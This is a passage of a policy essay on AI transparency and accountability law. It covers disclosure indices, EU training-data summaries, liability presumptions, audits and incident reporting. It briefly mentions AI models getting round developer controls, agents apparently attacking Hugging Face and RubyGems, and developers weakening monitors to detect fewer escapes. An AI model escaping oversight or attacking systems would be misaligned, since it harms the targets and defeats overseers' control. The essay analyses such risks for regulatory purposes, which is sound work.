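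Poor documentation is also common where nobody has much to hide. Developers share models on the website Hugging Face, where they can describe each one in a "model card". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that only 44 per cent of models there had a card. Many of the people who upload them are researchers and hobbyists with no regulator to fear. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards and the documents for five leading models, and found 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about how to use a model. It attributes these problems to the cost of good documentation, pressure to release quickly, teams that work separately and the lack of a common standard.

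Developers themselves don't know some of what inspectors want to know about their AI systems, so it isn't in any file. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and outsiders cannot examine it mainly because its vendor claims trade secrecy. A court could fix that by ordering disclosure. Rost argues that even full access to a frontier model's weights and training logs would leave important questions unanswered. Rost was the only rater, covered only six cases, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

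### Three editions of the Transparency Index

A company gets one point on the Index for each of 100 items it discloses adequately. The items cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (such as its abilities and risks) and how people use it. The latest edition came out in December 2025.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average score | Highest score |
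| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | The Index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the Index team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall after 2024 comes from a change in which companies the team scored, so most of the fall is not evidence that new laws made companies more guarded. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies in both editions fell by about 5 or 6 points on average. Seven of them lost points, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

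Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the team also changed the test. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the team made several others stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. A company can put unpublished information into its own report, and companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team compiled.

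The timing also makes AI laws an unlikely cause. In May 2025, the team and the companies chose which models to assess, and the companies wrote their reports by the end of June. The EU's duties for these models began on 2 August, and California's SB 53 took effect the following January. Wan and colleagues believe the EU's code of practice had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the code. The EU had passed the AI Act in 2024, however, so companies could have become more careful in anticipation, and the Index cannot rule this out.

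Nine unchanged items are too few to rank reliably which disclosures changed most across the industry. The changes at individual companies are clearer. Mistral lost 37 points, including all 15 it had for what goes into its models, after its flagship went from open-weight to closed. Meta lost 29 points, 13 of them for information about the model itself, and published no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute and energy use.

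Differences between companies are much larger than changes over time. IBM earned every point for disclosing what goes into its model, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM and Google are both American companies that sell in Europe, so the law alone can hardly explain why IBM scored 95 and Google 41. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to each company's choice. They also note that developers selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those with both business and consumer products. Business customers take on some of a model's risks and may insist on knowing more about it.

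Fear of liability is more plausible as a reason for silence about risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that risk reports could invite lawsuits. But a company might behave the same way even without that fear, because reports of danger don't help to sell a model as good test scores do.

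The Index covers only public information. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct disclosures to a private audience. A company could therefore score lower on the Index while regulators learn more about its models. Scores also depend on which items are assessed. Mamirov and colleagues used AI to score public documents, with heavy weight on safety, and put xAI among the best developers. On the Index, xAI tied for last place with 14 points, although that score was for an older model.

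### Training data and the copyright suits

Copyright law exposes AI developers to the same kind of liability as oversight rules do, though it was not written to oversee AI. In February 2023 Meta published a paper with a table of the datasets used to train its first Llama model, including Books3, a large collection of pirated books. In July three authors sued Meta and cited the paper as evidence. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta had probably settled on that wording before the suit, but other developers already faced similar claims. The table helped the authors' case, so any lawyer who saw the complaint had a good reason to advise against publishing another.

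The order of events at OpenAI fits this explanation less well. The company withheld the details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, three months before authors first sued it. Programmers had already sued over its coding model in November 2022, so it may have had copyright in mind, but it cited competition and safety as its reasons.

Fear of copyright suits probably made developers say less about their data, but most of them would not have said much anyway. In the Index, companies earned 31 per cent of the points for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15 per cent for disclosing the data's basic properties, such as its size. They earned only 26 per cent for computing power, although disclosing it carries no copyright risk. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. Using licensed data carries little copyright risk, so confidentiality clauses and competition better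 explain the other companies' silence.

Lawsuits also reveal facts that developers never volunteered. In a case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in 2025, the judge found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The public learned this only because someone sued, years after the downloads, and the finding covered only one developer.

### The EU's training-data summaries

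From 2 August 2025, the AI Act required developers of new models to publish a summary of each model's training content, using a template from the AI Office, but the AI Office could not enforce this for another year. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries, none from a major developer. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none.

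Developers published far more summaries as enforcement arrived. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries on 7 August. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 2 December the Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. Part of the increase came from new releases and a batch of summaries from Microsoft for its older Phi models.

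Anthropic's record suggests that enforcement mattered more than the duty itself. The tracker lists no summary for six Anthropic models released in the first seven months of the duty, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it lists summaries for Opus 4.7 and many later models.

The summaries contain much less than the template asks for. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires a list of the main ones. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. No summary mentioned a data source involved in a current lawsuit over AI training. Developers worried about copyright claims would probably leave such sources out, though the general vagueness also fits a wish to protect trade secrets.

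The best grades went to small developers such as the French company Pleias, which trains on openly licensed and public-domain text. Its newest summary got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+. Pleias has little reason to fear a copyright suit, but it also has no leading model for competitors to copy.

The template gives developers a reason to keep some datasets secret. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must list a private dataset that it obtained from a third party, and that isn't commercially licensed from rightsholders, only if the dataset is already publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough, so a developer that has kept such a dataset secret can leave it unnamed.

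Even so, the duty has produced new documents, including some from companies that had said almost nothing about their data for years. California has had a similar law, AB 2013, since January 2026. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, warn that outsiders can rarely check such statements, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing it. An author who finds no trace of her book in a model's answers still can't tell whether the developer used it.

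### What a good test would need

A researcher could measure a rule's effect by comparing similar firms just inside and just outside its scope, before and after it began. Suppose a law covers 20 developers and exempts 20 similar ones. Before the law, the covered developers publish an average of 50 items and the exempt ones 48. A year later, the averages are 44 and 38. The covered developers cut back by six items and the exempt ones by ten, so the law probably increased disclosure by about four items per covered developer. Looking only at the covered developers would wrongly suggest that the law reduced disclosure.

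No AI study seems to meet this standard. The Index has data from several years but no comparison group of exempt companies. The search that found null compliance in New York City took place only after the law took effect and did not cover employers elsewhere. The tracker of EU summaries covers only models required to have one.

A researcher could compare models released shortly before the EU's starting date of 2 August 2025 with those released shortly after. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models that went on the market before that date do not need a summary until August 2027. In a review of the summaries on his personal website, Kieran Maynard argues that the list of developers that have filed therefore mostly shows who released a model recently.

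The comparison would be imperfect, because developers choose their release dates and could launch a week early. It might also show little, because the AI Accountability Lab has found no summary for OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which both came out on 5 August 2025, three days after the duty began.

Researchers could not measure the rule's effect just by counting summaries, because the public gains little if developers publish the summary but cut the same details from their technical reports. The rule might also change which tests developers run or what they write down, and researchers could measure that only with access to internal records.

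### Restaurants and mines

Researchers have run this kind of test on older disclosure rules. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades, based on hygiene inspections, to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose afterwards and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

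Later research has weakened the result for illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. This criticism does not affect the rise in inspection scores, although inspectors may have become more willing to award an A.

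The evidence from mining is stronger. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the law only made them more prominent. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines the rule did not cover, before and after it took effect. Citations for safety violations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent. Some of the fall in injuries could be under-reporting, because mine operators report injuries themselves, but government inspectors issue the citations.

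In both cases the firm had to publish information that a public inspector produced. A restaurant owner who never checks his own kitchen can still get a bad grade. Inspectors visit every underground mine in the United States at least four times a year, whether or not the company does its own checks. The duty to publish therefore gave these firms no reason to stop testing, unlike the duty in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where only the firm can find out how harmful its product is.

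Most AI disclosure rules still rely on the developer's own account. An outside inspector with access to a model could test for herself what it does, so the developer could not avoid a bad result by choosing not to test. She would still need the developer's records to find out how the developer trained the model or what it did in the past.

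## Making missing tests and records costly

A firm that never ran a test can truthfully tell an inspector that it has no results. Some remedies are meant to make having no results at least as expensive for the firm as having a bad one. In the earlier testing illustration, this means raising L0, the award against a firm that did not know of a defect. Lawmakers can penalise firms for missing tests or records, or let courts presume that the missing evidence would have counted against the firm. They can also give the state ways to get the information from someone else.

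### Duties to look and to keep evidence

A duty to report accidents achieves little if the firm cannot detect them. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has less to report. LawAI wants California to require "reasonable incident detection procedures" to discourage wilful blindness.

LawAI's proposal would also require developers to report certain events whether or not anyone was harmed, including a model getting round its developer's controls, a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and the theft of unreleased weights. An inspector with network logs can check whether a model reached the open internet, but she can't easily check whether an event showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a judgement that SB 53 now leaves to the developer. Developers would still use some judgement,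 because they would also have to report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety. A developer could leave out events in that last group by not forming an opinion about them.

SB 53's incident rules cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. It would instead apply the reporting duty to the developer, so a company with one model above the threshold would report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including unreleased ones and those still in training. Keeping a model small or internal would then no longer exempt its accidents from reporting, though a company whose models all stay below the threshold would still be exempt.

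Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, but that helps only if they still have the evidence when they recognise the incident. OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May, and outside researchers made the link public in September. By then, a developer that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have had no logs from May left to preserve. A detection duty therefore also needs a minimum retention period for ordinary logs.

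A duty to have "reasonable" detection procedures can leave a developer room to detect fewer incidents. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks a day, and its monitoring software flags 2,000 of them for reviewers who have time to read 200. The developer raises the alarm threshold until the software flags only 200. It still has a detection procedure but finds fewer incidents. A regulator could expose the change by regularly staging 50 harmless escapes without warning the reviewers and counting how many they catch. If the count falls from 45 to 10, a drop in reported incidents does not mean that the models have become safer.

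Experience with American lorry drivers suggests that a duty to keep a specified record can improve the behaviour it records while other behaviour gets worse. The law limits driving hours, and drivers used to log their hours on paper, where they were easy to falsify. Since December 2017 most lorries have had to carry a device that records driving time from the engine, which makes the record hard to fake. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that drivers then kept to the limits much more often. But accidents did not fall, and inspectors caught more drivers speeding or driving unsafely, especially at small companies. A likely reason is that drivers had less time to cover the same distance.

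California has begun to consider stronger duties. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked a state agency to study whether large developers should have independent verifiers on site, and whether the definition of a critical safety incident should include loss of control. The order did not bind developers. The resulting recommendations appeared two months later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. This would address a gap in SB 53, which lets developers write the safety frameworks they have to follow. The changes would still require new legislation, and Newsom leaves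 office in January 2027.

### When a court may assume the worst

An adverse inference lets a court or regulator assume that evidence a party did not produce or keep was unfavourable to that party. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic files that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the files were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Judge Donato made that finding against Google. If the party was only careless, the judge can only repair the damage to the other side's case. A firm that never created the record, or deleted it before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, has broken no duty under this rule.

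Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, liability does not depend on intent. Suppose Eva, who has diabetes, uses a phone app that recommends insulin doses and first went on the market in 2027. It recommends three times her usual dose, and she spends a week in hospital. To win compensation, she would normally have to prove that the app was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury.

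Under Article 9, she can ask the court for the manufacturer's evidence once she has shown enough to make her claim plausible, for example with a screenshot and her hospital records. She requests the dose tests from before release and the log of that evening. The court can order disclosure of relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only what is necessary and proportionate.

If the manufacturer has a test report and refuses to hand it over, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, as a wrong dose recommendation typically causes an overdose. Eva would then have little left to prove except her injury.

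The outcome is less certain if the manufacturer never ran the tests. It can argue that it had nothing at its disposal and so has not failed to disclose anything. On that reading, the presumption would apply to a firm that tests and hides the result but not to one that avoids testing. The law firm Freshfields considers the wording of Article 9 rather unclear. Courts in different countries may therefore disagree until the EU's Court of Justice decides.

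Eva could obtain a presumption of defect in other ways. She could show that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, which, according to the directive's preamble, includes cases where a product lacks the means of logging that the law requires. She could also argue that a tripled dose was an obvious malfunction. Failing that, the court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. Under the first route, a missing record can itself lead to the presumption, but only if another law requires the record. The AI Act's logging duty for AI in medical devices does not start until August 2028.

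The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. It could run the archived version of the app on Eva's glucose readings and show that the app recommends a safe dose, which would suggest that she mistyped a number. It can do this only if it kept the old version, so keeping records benefits the manufacturer however courts interpret Article 9.

Suppose a manufacturer would lose 80 per cent of lawsuits if it disclosed a very bad test report, and 40 per cent if it disclosed a mediocre one. With no report, it would lose 30 per cent without a presumption and 70 per cent with one. A manufacturer that has not yet tested, and thinks both results equally likely, expects to lose 60 per cent if it tests and discloses. It therefore does better to test only if courts apply the presumption to missing tests.

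Even with the presumption, a manufacturer that already holds the very bad report does slightly better by hiding it, since it would lose 70 per cent of cases instead of 80. Courts would need to add a penalty for concealment, such as a fine or an automatic loss.

A presumption can also be unfair. People can generally sue for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, while the AI Act requires many logs to be kept for only six months. A manufacturer that deletes its users' health data in the seventh month to protect their privacy may find years later that it has deleted the evidence it needs to defend itself. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict between privacy and evidence by requiring manufacturers to keep software versions and test results for ten years and personal logs for a shorter time.

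### Covered unless the firm registers an exemption

A presumption helps only after someone has been harmed and sues, so it does not help an outsider who wants to know whether New York City's hiring law covers a bank's tool. A rule could instead cover every tool that scores applicants unless the employer files a public claim of exemption. The EU's AI Act does part of this with its register of exemption claims. Self-exemption would be risky only if outsiders also had a right to challenge a claim and the employer had to prove it.

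For example, the bank might register its CV-screening tool as exempt because recruiters make the decisions. If a rejected applicant objected, the city would give the bank 60 days to show that its recruiters reach much the same decisions without seeing the scores. If the bank had no such evidence, the law would apply. Employers that use no tool would still publish nothing, so the city might also have to ask every large employer whether it uses one.

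The EU has regulated chemicals in a similar way since 2007 under a principle known as "no data, no market". Companies that make or import a tonne or more of a chemical a year must register it, with safety data, before they may sell it. This gives them a stronger reason to file something than to file it properly. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the high-volume chemicals they had checked had files that did not meet the legal requirements.

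An authority that receives thousands of exemption claims could read only a sample. Suppose an audit costs an employer $20,000 and the city checks one claim in twenty. The fine for a false claim must then exceed $400,000 to make lying unprofitable. At the law's present maximum of $1,500 a day, fines would take almost nine months to reach that amount. The city could check more claims instead of raising the fine, but checks require staff with technical knowledge, which the responsible department has lacked.

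### Inspections that firms cannot predict

Inspectors can also gather their own information, but a firm that knows when they are coming can prepare. The best measurement of this comes from air pollution. Many American monitoring stations sample fine particles only once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to estimate particle levels around these stations on both monitored and unmonitored days.

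The air was about 1.6 per cent dirtier on unmonitored days. Weather does not follow the six-day monitoring cycle, and the monitored day moves through the week, so neither wind nor weekends can explain the gap. The gap disappeared where a monitoring station closed. It was larger when an area was in danger of breaking the legal limit, which suggests that somebody was managing the readings. Local governments may have been partly responsible, as they issued more pollution warnings on monitored days. The average gap is small only because most polluters had no reason or no means to adjust from one day to the next.

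An AI developer can change its conduct for an announced inspection more easily than a factory can. It could assign its best reviewers that week or turn on a filter it normally leaves off to save money. An inspector could avoid this by buying access to a public model as an ordinary customer and testing it at random times. For internal models, she would need a legal right to arrive unannounced and request the logs and model version from a randomly chosen day in the past month. A surprise visit would still not reveal tests that nobody ran, and an agency with a handful of specialists could make few such visits.

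Employees can provide information that no log contains, such as that a manager cancelled a study. Because six current and former employees came forward, inspectors and the public learned how Meta's lawyers allegedly restricted research. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of them to light, a larger share than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. The study could not include undiscovered frauds, and it concerns accounting, where staff can usually recognise an offence.

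SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections apply to staff who assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of suspected violations, but deciding to run fewer tests may be legal. A broader duty to test would protect more whistleblowers, because employees could then report a skipped test as a violation.

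### Audits and investigations under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for outside scrutiny is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and seems to have gone no further by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes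 it before its term ends in early January.

The bill would require every "large" frontier developer to have an annual audit, and a government-licensed verification organisation to assess "very large" ones continuously.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Audit every year |
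| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also a licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months |

The assessments of very large developers would cover models they use only internally. Verifiers could see unredacted records and question staff, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not revise it first. The government could order an extra assessment when needed, such as after an incident or to check earlier findings. Verifiers would have to describe any limits on their access, which would reveal any refusal by the developer to grant it. These provisions would address several kinds of avoidance because the developer would no longer decide alone what to examine or record.

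However, the bill leaves the developer to choose and hire its own auditor or verifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

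The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments are similar to the repeat measurements, and the Act forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the result. But auditors would still have a reason to please a developer who might hire them again the next year. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct, so they would mainly fear losing their licence. Randomly assigning verifiers would be a stronger safeguard, if there were enough qualified ones.

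The bill has other gaps. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would start only when a developer had learned enough to believe that one had occurred. Developers would have to describe how they identify incidents, but they would not have to meet any standard for detecting them. The government could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, even though better training methods will allow developers to train powerful models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not be audited, because a developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and spending thresholds. The bill does not provide for unannounced inspections or protect whistleblowers.

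It would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. SB 53's main duties would no longer apply, and California could not adopt LawAI's amendments, including the state power to compel testimony and choose which questions a developer must investigate. OpenAI limited the scope of the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which shows why that power could matter. A single federal rule would be weaker on detection and investigation than what California is considering, though it would spare developers from answering to several states.

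### Strict liability and firms that cannot pay

Audits can miss a danger, and a firm may know far more about its product than any auditor. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to use that knowledge, because the firm pays for harm whether or not it knew of the defect.

The Product Liability Directive comes close to this. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, so the manufacturer of Eva's insulin app could not rely on its own failure to look. The defence may still favour AI developers, who can often argue that no reliable test for a particular failure existed. It also becomes stronger if the whole industry neglects research on that failure.

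Strict liability no longer deters firms effectively when the damage exceeds what they own, as Guerreiro and colleagues showed for AI trials. The directive allows member states to compensate victims from a fund if the liable company is insolvent, but the fund gives developers no extra reason to test.

Compulsory insurance or a bond can restore some of that reason. From 2001, Texas required oil and gas producers to have one or the other to cover environmental damage, starting as their annual permits expired. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that about 6 per cent of producers left the market immediately. These producers were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution problems, including those that threaten groundwater, fell sharply afterwards.

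The cost of plugging an oil well is fairly predictable, whereas nobody can say how large a bond would cover an AI system that helped cause an epidemic. Insurers may also fail to demand tests, as they failed to demand written reports after cyberattacks. Insurance seems better suited to accidents like Eva's, which are frequent and limited enough to price. For the worst risks, the state would still have to require the tests directly.

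### Small firms, paperwork and trade secrets

The Texas result supports the common objection that such rules drive out small firms. Some of those firms had survived only because other people bore their risks, but a fixed cost also hurts careful small firms. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by exempting developers below its financial limits from the audits. For ordinary products, firms can share the cost. If the vendor of a CV-screening tool commissions one $20,000 audit for 200 customers, each customer pays $100. Results pooled across customers might hide bias caused by one employer's cut-off, so the larger employers would still need their own checks.

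Outsiders can also learn very little from many required documents. The developers who named no specific websites in their EU training-data summaries had still published a summary. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring records that let someone else repeat the work. An inspector can't check the statement "The tool passed our internal bias review" on its own. With the version of the tool, the CVs used, the scores and the method of comparison, she could rerun the review and compare the results. These records take longer to check than a statement, but a developer that ran the test should already have most of them.

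Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit who sees a record than to avoid making one. European courts can order measures to keep disclosed evidence confidential during and after a product liability case. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could make its annual auditors read sensitive files on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The ban on notes could make an audit worse, since it is hard to judge a thousand pages of test results from memory. The developer could also black out parts of the published report if it explained why and sent the government a full copy. Officials could challenge excessive redactions in the verifiers' reports, but journalists and researchers would have no right to do so.

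## Protecting firms that test, record and report

Lawmakers can also reduce the penalty firms face for having tested for defects. In the earlier testing example, this means lowering L1, the award against a firm that knew of a defect, instead of raising L0.

In the early 1990s, the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The company disclosed the violations, and the state used that disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, the state would never have known of the violations otherwise. Colorado and many other states later passed laws to protect firms that audit themselves.

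Such protection comes in several forms. Suppose the developer of the CV-screening tool tests it in March and finds that it marks down foreign degrees. The developer fixes the tool in April, and an applicant whom the tool rejected in February sues in June.

- A privilege for documents keeps the test report from her, but she can still win with other evidence, such as the scores.
- Immunity from liability ends her case, however good her evidence is.
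- A reduced penalty leaves her compensation alone and spares the developer a fine or punitive damages.
- Confidential reporting leaves her lawsuit as it was. The developer or one of its engineers describes the flaw to a body that cannot punish anyone, and that body warns other developers without naming the source.

Any of these can be a safe harbour, which protects a firm only if it meets stated conditions, such as reporting promptly.

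### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and flew into a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

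From 1968, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not punish pilots who reported near collisions in the air, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post that reproduces the agency's own chronology. The FAA ended this policy in 1971 because it thought it had enough data. In 1975 it announced a broader scheme that it would run itself, but the pilots' union wanted a third party to handle the reports. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

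A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can describe the mistake on a NASA form. NASA removes the strip with her name, posts it back to her and keeps no record of who she is. If the FAA learns of the mistake from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she proves that she reported within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years.

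The FAA may not use the report itself against the person who filed it unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) states that the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts by April 2026. NASA also credits the reports with contributing to a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions during critical parts of a flight.

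These figures show that aviation staff are willing to report, but not how many accidents the system has prevented. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal programme to measure the system's effectiveness. Near misses also don't always happen where accidents do. In the FAA's first study, most of the hazardous near misses that pilots reported in 1968 were in crowded airspace near large airports. But most of that year's 38 collisions were in uncrowded airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control.

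NASA describes its Aviation Safety Reporting System as one for individuals, so a pilot can report without asking her airline. An AI company that reports its own failure has to consider its shareholders and trade secrets, and may face much larger claims than a pilot would. The nearest equivalent in AI would therefore be a channel that lets engineers report without asking their employer.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries. It finds that few systems served both learning and accountability, because fear of a fine discourages the candid reports that learning requires. It also suggests that a regulator may not welcome reports that make its own work look bad. A state that wanted both learning and accountability could require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator and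 let their staff report near misses to someone else.

### When a discount works

In Pfaff and Sanchirico's mathematical model, a firm must investigate to learn what harm it causes and how to fix it. Investigating costs money and, like monitoring in Arlen and Kraakman's model, makes the regulator more likely to discover the harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that a fine set to make firms fix the harm they find will be too low to make them look for it.

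Suppose a factory causes $100,000 of harm, and an investigation costs $20,000. The repair is equally likely to cost $40,000, which is worth paying, or $150,000, which is not. Investigating saves society $30,000 on average, before subtracting the $20,000 it costs. If the firm has investigated, the regulator discovers the harm half the time. If it hasn't, the regulator discovers the harm a quarter of the time.

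With a fine of $200,000, a firm that has investigated faces an expected penalty of $100,000, equal to the harm, so it makes the cheap repair. But a firm that never investigates faces an expected penalty of only $50,000. The table compares this fine with three alternatives.

| Fine | Expected cost without investigating | Expected cost with investigating | What the firm does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
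| $200,000 for every firm | $50,000 | $90,000 | Does not investigate |
| $40,000 if the firm investigated, $200,000 if not | $50,000 | $40,000 | Investigates but repairs nothing |
| $200,000, waived if the firm investigated and the repair cost more than the harm | $50,000 | $40,000 | Investigates and makes the cheap repair |
| $200,000 if the firm investigated, $400,000 if not | $100,000 | $90,000 | Investigates and makes the cheap repair |

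In this example, greatly reducing the fine for firms that look for flaws works poorly, because it makes the fine cheaper than any repair. Waiving the fine only for harm that was too expensive to fix works better, but the regulator has to know what the repair would have cost. That may be difficult with AI, since a developer can often argue that nobody knows how to remove a flaw completely, even though it could still have decided not to release the system.

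As their benchmark, Pfaff and Sanchirico use solutions like doubling the fine for firms that did not investigate. A firm that investigates escapes the higher fine whether or not it discloses or repairs anything. Since regulators often cannot see whether a firm has investigated, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using indirect signs: how the regulator discovered the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and whether the firm made repairs.

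### What American polluters confessed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced penalties under its Audit Policy since December 1995. It waives the whole "gravity" part of a fine, which reflects how serious the violation was, if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing. The firm must also disclose the violation within 21 days (originally 10), correct it within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate. A firm that found the violation another way can get a 75 per cent reduction. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify, nor do disclosures that a regulator or claimant prompted.

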